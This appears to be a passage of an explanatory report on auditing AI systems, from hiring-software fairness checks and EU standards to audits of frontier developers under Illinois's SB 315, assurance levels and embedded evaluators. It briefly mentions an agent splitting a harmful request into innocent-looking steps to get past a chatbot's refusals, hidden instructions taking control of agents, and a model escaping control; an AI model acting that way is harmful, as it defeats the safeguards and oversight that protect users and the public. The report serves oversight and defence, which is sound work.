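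The criteria must fit services as different as translation and fraud detection, so they mostly require the provider to assess something, set its own requirements and act on the results. The provider must examine where bias might arise, measure it and deal with what it finds, but the catalogue sets no universal limit on how much bias may remain. A report without objections therefore does not mean that a service is free of bias or suits a particular customer. An employer who rents the ranking model as a cloud service would still have to check which tests the vendor ran and decide whether the job applications used in them resemble those it receives.

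AIC4 is also older than today's chatbots and AI agents, so an auditor who applies it to them needs additional criteria. BSI released a draft of a new catalogue, A5, in July 2026. While A5 is a draft, a provider can use it to prepare but should not present a comparison with it as a finished audit.

### European and international standards

The AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their members are national standards bodies, which nominate experts to write the drafts and vote on the results. Many of the experts work for companies, which can afford to send staff to years of meetings. Organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses can take part at European level, but they can't vote on the drafts as national bodies do.

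Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal duties it covers. A provider can comply another way but then has to show that its method is good enough, so in practice the people who write the standard decide what most auditors will check.

The standards have taken longer than the legislature planned. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but most of the main ones were still in development in July 2026.

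Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems, including software that sorts CVs, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for such software until December 2027 at the latest, because the standards were late. A delay gives the drafters time, but it also means that when companies' experts disagree, applicants wait longer for protection.

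ISO and the IEC are drafting ISO/IEC 42007, a guide for people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. A scheme sets out what an assessor examines, which requirements apply and how the assessor reaches a decision. ISO/IEC 42001 covers management systems and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that certify them, while the new guide would help with assessments of the AI systems themselves. It would not set the limits, so a scheme for hiring software would still need someone to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

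### The four authors compared

| Author | Precision | Expertise | Speed | Exposure to the auditee's interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Exact formula, but a vague scope and no pass mark | Rules drafted after public comment; technical advice available but little used in enforcement | About 20 months from passing the law to its start | Employers decide whether the law covers them and choose the auditor |
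| Audited platforms | Varies, since each platform interprets undefined terms | Best knowledge of their own systems | Can revise benchmarks between yearly audits | Highest, because the platform supplies the benchmark and hires the auditor |
| BSI | Detailed duties to assess and document, without universal limits | Specialists in computer security | Five years from AIC4 to the A5 draft | Lower for the catalogue, but the provider sets its own requirements |
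| Standards bodies | Detailed procedures; the draft on risk management sets no acceptable level of risk | Broad, with experts from many countries and industries | Most standards unfinished three years after the request | Considerable, because companies' staff help to write the text |

New York City's precise audit rules still left room for the auditees' interests. The department fixed the formula, but employers could decide whether the law covered their tool, which data went into the audit and, in effect, whether anybody saw the result. According to research by Groves and colleagues, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, industry lobbying had also influenced the definition of the tools and helped keep disability and age out of the audits. A legislature is therefore less independent of the auditees than its formal position suggests.

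The DSA audits had weaker criteria than New York's but better coverage. The Commission designates the platforms, so none of them can decide for itself that the law does not apply, and all nineteen published two rounds of reports. Outsiders could therefore read FTI's criticism of X and notice when the next auditor withheld its conclusions. In New York, an employer with an equally bad report could keep it private without anyone knowing it existed. If a legislature can't get both right, a clear scope with compulsory publication is probably more useful than an exact formula.

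Expertise and independence are harder to combine, because the people who understand a system best usually work for its developer. A regulator that excludes them may write criteria that nobody can apply, but it can let them contribute without giving them the final choice. For the ranking model, the vendor knows the data, so it could propose how to measure the chance that a suitable applicant's application is read. A public agency could then set the smallest acceptable ratio and the minimum sample, after hearing from applicants as well as employers. If this took three years, the agency could publish a provisional limit in the meantime and require every audit to report the result against that limit.

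## Auditing the developers of the most capable models

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Unlike the vendor of the ranking model, which sells one product for one purpose, a frontier developer runs many models at once, changes them often, and cannot list everything its customers do with them. It may also keep some models for its own staff, so an auditor who tests only what customers can buy may never see the riskiest one.

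*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, sets out how to audit the companies that develop the most capable models. It calls for auditors to verify what a company says about its safety and security, for instance that it tested a model for its ability to assist cyberattacks. It also calls for them to compare the company's systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Without this comparison, auditors would have to approve a company that honestly described poor tests.

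### Four kinds of risk and one company

Brundage and colleagues organise the audit around four categories of risk:

- *Intentional misuse*: someone uses a model to do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack, making a biological weapon or committing fraud.
- *Unintended behaviour*: a system does something that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files.
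- *Information security*: someone steals a model or tampers with it, or steals research or customers' data.
- *Emergent social phenomena*: harm grows out of the way people relate to a system, as in emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

They compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is a useful check, but an incident database provides little evidence about slow changes, such as the gradual loss of skills and the transformation of the economy, which the proposal deliberately leaves out. Discrimination in hiring also has no category of its own, so an employer whose ranking model runs on an audited frontier model still needs a fairness audit.

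The audit covers the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, the auditor may examine the best-known chatbot while an internal version with fewer safeguards carries more risk, or the company may relax a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. A chatbot that refuses harmful requests may comply when it is part of an agent that breaks such a request into innocent-looking steps. Finally, a company may protect its public service well but its stored parameters badly, and a thief who copies the parameters can run the model without the company's filters.

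The auditor looks at models and the software around them, at computing hardware, and at governance. Checking hardware can reveal a large training run that the company has not mentioned, because the run still uses chips. Governance includes who can stop a release and whether staff feel free to object to one.

Auditors should also state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding should lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Suppose an auditor finds that a model gives little help with cyberattacks when it cannot run code. If the company later lets it run code, the finding lapses until someone repeats the test. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically.

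They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how much a system must change before an audit finding no longer applies. If every adjustment to a filter counts, few findings will stay valid for a week, but if only a new model counts, the company can weaken its filters and still keep its favorable report.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) grades how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Higher levels require more time and deeper access, and the auditor relies less on what the company says.

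| Level | Time and access | Reliance on the company's statements | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | Heavy; the auditor takes most statements at face value | Three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internal values, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Moderate; the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them | The company's own capability tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure |
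| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, training data, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Low; the auditor assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Almost none; the audit should detect deception by a determined company with ample resources | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

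Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first audits at AAL-1. The review was done by METR, a research organisation that evaluates models and employs three of Brundage's co-authors. They admit that some other fields would not consider such a limited examination an audit. An AAL-1 auditor can miss abilities that take skill to elicit and has almost no defence against concealment. The Transluce study of Claude models showed that even the results of honest queries can shift slightly with the apparent identity of the person asking.

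An AAL-2 auditor can discover more about a company's testing practices than an AAL-1 auditor can. Suppose a company ran a dangerous-capability test five times with different settings and reported only the lowest score. An AAL-1 auditor would read the reported score and perhaps run a separate test. An AAL-2 auditor would also see samples of the testing logs and repeat some of the company's tests, so they would have a fair chance of finding the other four runs.

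### Why the upper two levels are out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought that with enough investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain.

It is hard for an auditor at these levels to establish that the company has left out nothing important, because even a small omission can be serious. An employee can, for example, carry a model's parameters out of a data centre on a USB stick. One proposed method, compute accounting, looks for omissions by comparing a company's recorded uses of its chips with the total computing those chips could have done.

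Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records show 40 million for training known models, 25 million for serving customers and 3 million for maintenance, which leaves 4 million unexplained. That is less than 6% of the total, but if training a dangerous model takes 2 million chip-hours, the company could have trained two of them in secret. To rule this out, the auditor would need much more precise records and a way to be sure nobody had falsified them.

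Another obstacle is that the information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to keep secret, a problem also found in arms control. Researchers have tested a system in which the auditor and the company each keep their material hidden from the other, but only on small models that no customer uses. Zero-knowledge proofs could also help, but they still take too much computation to be practical for the most capable models.

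The third obstacle is that a company can switch off a safeguard in seconds, so even complete audit findings may soon be out of date. Continuous monitoring would have to detect such changes without giving outsiders a new way into the company's systems.

### No agreed criteria

An assurance level indicates how far to trust a finding, but the auditor also needs criteria to judge the company against. According to Brundage and colleagues, no criteria for frontier AI audits are yet universally accepted or detailed enough to apply. Existing laws mostly require companies to have safety policies and contain few rules about what the policies must achieve.

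That leaves the companies' own safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and reduce severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found many of their commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would score 54% on the study's scale, while the median score was about 18%. Several companies had published fuller versions by July 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

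Some people have proposed that governments set a maximum level of risk and leave private bodies to work out how to stay below it. Governments would then make the central choice, but auditors could not check that the risk was below the limit by waiting for disasters. If the limit were one catastrophe per 10,000 company-years, the statistical rule used earlier for failure-free tests would require about 30,000 company-years without one. The criteria would have to cover things auditors can observe, such as how often a safeguard fails under attack, and someone would have to argue that these are a fair guide to the larger risk.

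Brundage and colleagues want criteria fixed in advance, but they also want auditors free to choose their own measures and widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected. These aims are compatible if the auditor records the measure and the pass mark before each test, including any added during the audit.

### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, will require audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the state senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the house passed it 110 to 0. Earlier laws in California and New York mainly require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the significant new requirement.

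The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Later training counts towards the total, so a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations at first and another 2 × 10²⁵ in fine-tuning is over the limit. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier AI by what a model can do, because ability is more closely related to risk. The Illinois General Assembly chose a computing threshold, which is easier to check, but a model trained more efficiently could fall below it and be as capable as one above it.

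Each covered company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This definition is much narrower than the four categories above and excludes, for example, emotional dependence on a chatbot.

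The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards, the security of model parameters, and the risks of using models inside the company. The Act does not set the thresholds or a minimum strength for the safeguards.

Once a year, an outside auditor compares the company's conduct with these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must report:

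- whether the company has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls
- the methods used, the kinds of information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest.

The Act does not define "substantially", so auditors will have to decide what it means. A company that tested 11 of its 12 models before release complied 92% of the time, but that percentage would hide a serious lapse if the untested model was the most capable one.

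The independence rules bar the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and they bar payment that depends on the audit's result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit provisions do not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client or require a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with a client. Both protections are common in financial auditing, where a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence.

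The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit provisions don't expressly require tests on the models themselves, so the audit could be almost entirely a process audit.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can also request the report, but the Act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty begins on 1 January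 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

### What an audit of a vague framework could conclude

The value of the Illinois audit depends on what each company promises. The table gives three invented commitments. The first two come from a company with a vague framework, and the third comes from a company with a precise one.

| Published commitment | What the auditor finds | Likely conclusion |
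|---|---|---|
| "We assess dangerous biological capabilities before release." | Two employees questioned the model for an afternoon and wrote half a page | The company did what it promised |
| "We apply safeguards appropriate to the risk." | A manager's note calls the filter appropriate | No deviation that the auditor can demonstrate |
| "If a model completes more than 20 of our 100 biology tasks, we release it only with a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous test requests." | The model completed 26 tasks, the filter blocked 97%, and the company released the model | A material deviation |

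The company with the precise framework tested more thoroughly and probably has the better filter, but it gets the worse audit report. Its lawyers may advise it to replace "99%" with "a high proportion" before the next audit. Platforms have a similar incentive to be vague under the EU's Digital Services Act, since they supply the benchmarks for their own audits.

The Illinois auditor has some means of resisting this. A framework that never mentioned thresholds would fail to cover a required subject. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, and could report that one manager both wanted the release and approved the safeguards. The report on the vague company might read:

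> The company assessed the model before release, as its framework requires. The assessment took an afternoon, and the framework does not specify how thorough it must be. We found no rule for deciding whether safeguards are appropriate. We can therefore conclude that the company approved the safeguards, but not that they are adequate.

This would be much more useful than "substantially complied" alone, but a company that dislikes such candour can look for another auditor the next year.

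### The argument for starting with a modest audit

A modest audit can still be useful. It catches plain falsehoods, such as a test that the company announced but never ran. Staff who expect an outsider to ask for records are more likely to keep them, and later auditors will need those records. If the auditor states publicly that a framework is too vague to audit, legislators and customers have something specific to demand. An audit also gives auditors practice, which they need because few people now know how to examine a frontier developer, and those who do often own shares in one.

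Cost is a weak objection to compulsory audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that Illinois covers, $600,000 is 0.12% of annual revenue. Waiting for AAL-3 would delay compulsory audits for years while the models become more capable.

The serious objection to a modest audit is that people will read too much into it. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap" because the public believes an audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This could happen if a court or legislature accepted a shallow audit as proof that a company had been careful. Brundage and colleagues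 raise the same concern about offering companies broad protection from liability in return for weak audits.

On balance, the modest audit is the right first step, as long as the auditor states the audit's level and limits on the first page and the company gets no legal immunity for passing. Both conditions are easy to meet, and without them the audit could leave the public worse informed than no audit would.

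### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

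The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on a timetable. Stan lists what each company has now promised:

- by 31 December 2026, to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

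Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding. The commitments set no date for finishing an audit and do not specify who may act as an auditor, what access the auditor gets, which models the audit covers, or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an accounting firm for a review of its password rules.

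The companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would presumably apply. An auditor hired before the standards are ready may be asked to help write them, and would then be judging its own work. It would be safer for the company to write the standards and for the auditor to comment only on whether a draft is clear enough to test.

Some of the people who call for stricter terms would earn money from them, because a detailed standard would bring their organisations more work than a vague one. Desai, who warned about narrow audits, runs the assurance firm Schellman. Staff of Apollo Research, which evaluates models, and of UL Solutions, a commercial testing company, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. However, anyone can check the criticism without trusting the people who make it, by comparing the published commitments with a list of what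 an audit needs.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An audit achieves little if the company ignores the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence of what companies had done in response to evaluators' findings. The researchers identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

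They then narrowed these to 211 unfavourable results about a named model or developer that could point to a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and linked it to the finding.

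For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), there was no such response. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

A company that fixed a fault quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded, so the 86% does not measure how often companies ignored a problem. Companies have reasons to fix faults quietly, since describing a fix can help attackers. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which British and American government testers found faults and the developers dealt with them before release. But even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, that would leave 77 of the 179 findings, or 43%, without an adequate response. Casper has long argued for deeper outside scrutiny and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so a replication by others would be valuable, especially of the judgements about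 what counted as "proportionate".

Based on the study, auditors could add a criterion requiring the company to answer every serious finding in writing within, say, 60 days, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing. The next auditor could check those answers and repeat the failed tests. Illinois's audit provisions require the auditor to make recommendations but do not require the company to adopt or answer them. The Belfer researchers note that overseers of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance have formal procedures for such follow-up.

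### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that outside evaluators work continuously inside AI companies instead of visiting once a year. American regulators already do something similar at nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions, where resident inspectors may see at least as much as the staff do.

The main advantage of an embedded evaluator is being present when problems occur. Suppose a company switches off a safeguard for five working days and leaves no clear record. An auditor who visits for ten consecutive working days in a year of 250 has only about a 6% chance of being there during any part of the lapse. An embedded evaluator would be there throughout, and could attend a meeting where managers decide to release a model despite a poor test result. Embedding evaluators would also help with models that only the company's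 own staff use.

One objection is capture, where evaluators come to share the company's point of view. They would eat lunch with the engineers, depend on them for explanations, and perhaps hope for a job at the company. Brundage and colleagues draw a related lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which they see commercial pressure overriding safety under a system that relied too much on the manufacturer to certify itself. People already question evaluators' independence when they work less closely with companies. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that when Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators, there were many questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

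Another objection is that an evaluator may see everything but be allowed to publish very little. If the company controls the text, the published report might say that the evaluators raised a concern and that management considered it, but redact what the concern was. Outsiders need findings they can use, and giving an evaluator access does not by itself provide them. Brookings' commentary on companies' promises of access, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), makes this distinction in its title.

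Neither objection is a reason to reject the proposal, but each calls for a safeguard. To limit capture, a public body or a common fund could pay the evaluators, move them to another company every two years, and bar them from working for a company they had evaluated for some time afterward. To limit redaction, a regulator could receive the full text, and an independent arbitrator could settle disputes about what to remove from the public version. Brundage and colleagues also suggest arbitration, along with a statement from the auditor that any published summary is fair. Amodei runs one of the companies that the evaluators would watch, so he should not decide these terms.

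Embedded evaluators should also not replace annual auditors. An evaluator who approved a company's test in March will find it awkward to criticise that test in December. A separate auditor could examine the embedded team's work along with the company's.

### AIUC-1 and testing every three months

AIUC-1, a commercial certification standard for AI agents, already combines annual audits with more frequent tests. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which links certification to insurance. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor checks the policies and controls of the company seeking certification, and testers try to make the agent fail. For instance, they test whether hidden instructions can take control of the agent, whether it produces harmful or invented answers, and whether it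 misuses its tools.

The certificate lasts a year, and the technical tests must be repeated at least every three months. This suits changing systems much better than a single annual test. But a vendor that updates its agent every week may release a dozen updates between rounds of tests, so a customer should ask which version the testers last examined.

AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent and the organisation that offers it. A customer-service agent could earn the certificate even if the company that trained the underlying model stores the model's parameters carelessly or runs riskier models internally. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

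Insurance gives AIUC a reason to set demanding tests, because an insurer that underestimates the risk pays for it in claims. But a certifier also earns more if many companies pass, and two of AIUC's staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. The insurance incentive is weakest for the catastrophes that concern the Illinois legislature. A policy has a maximum payout, so an insurer has little financial reason to distinguish between an accident that just reaches that limit and one a thousand times worse.
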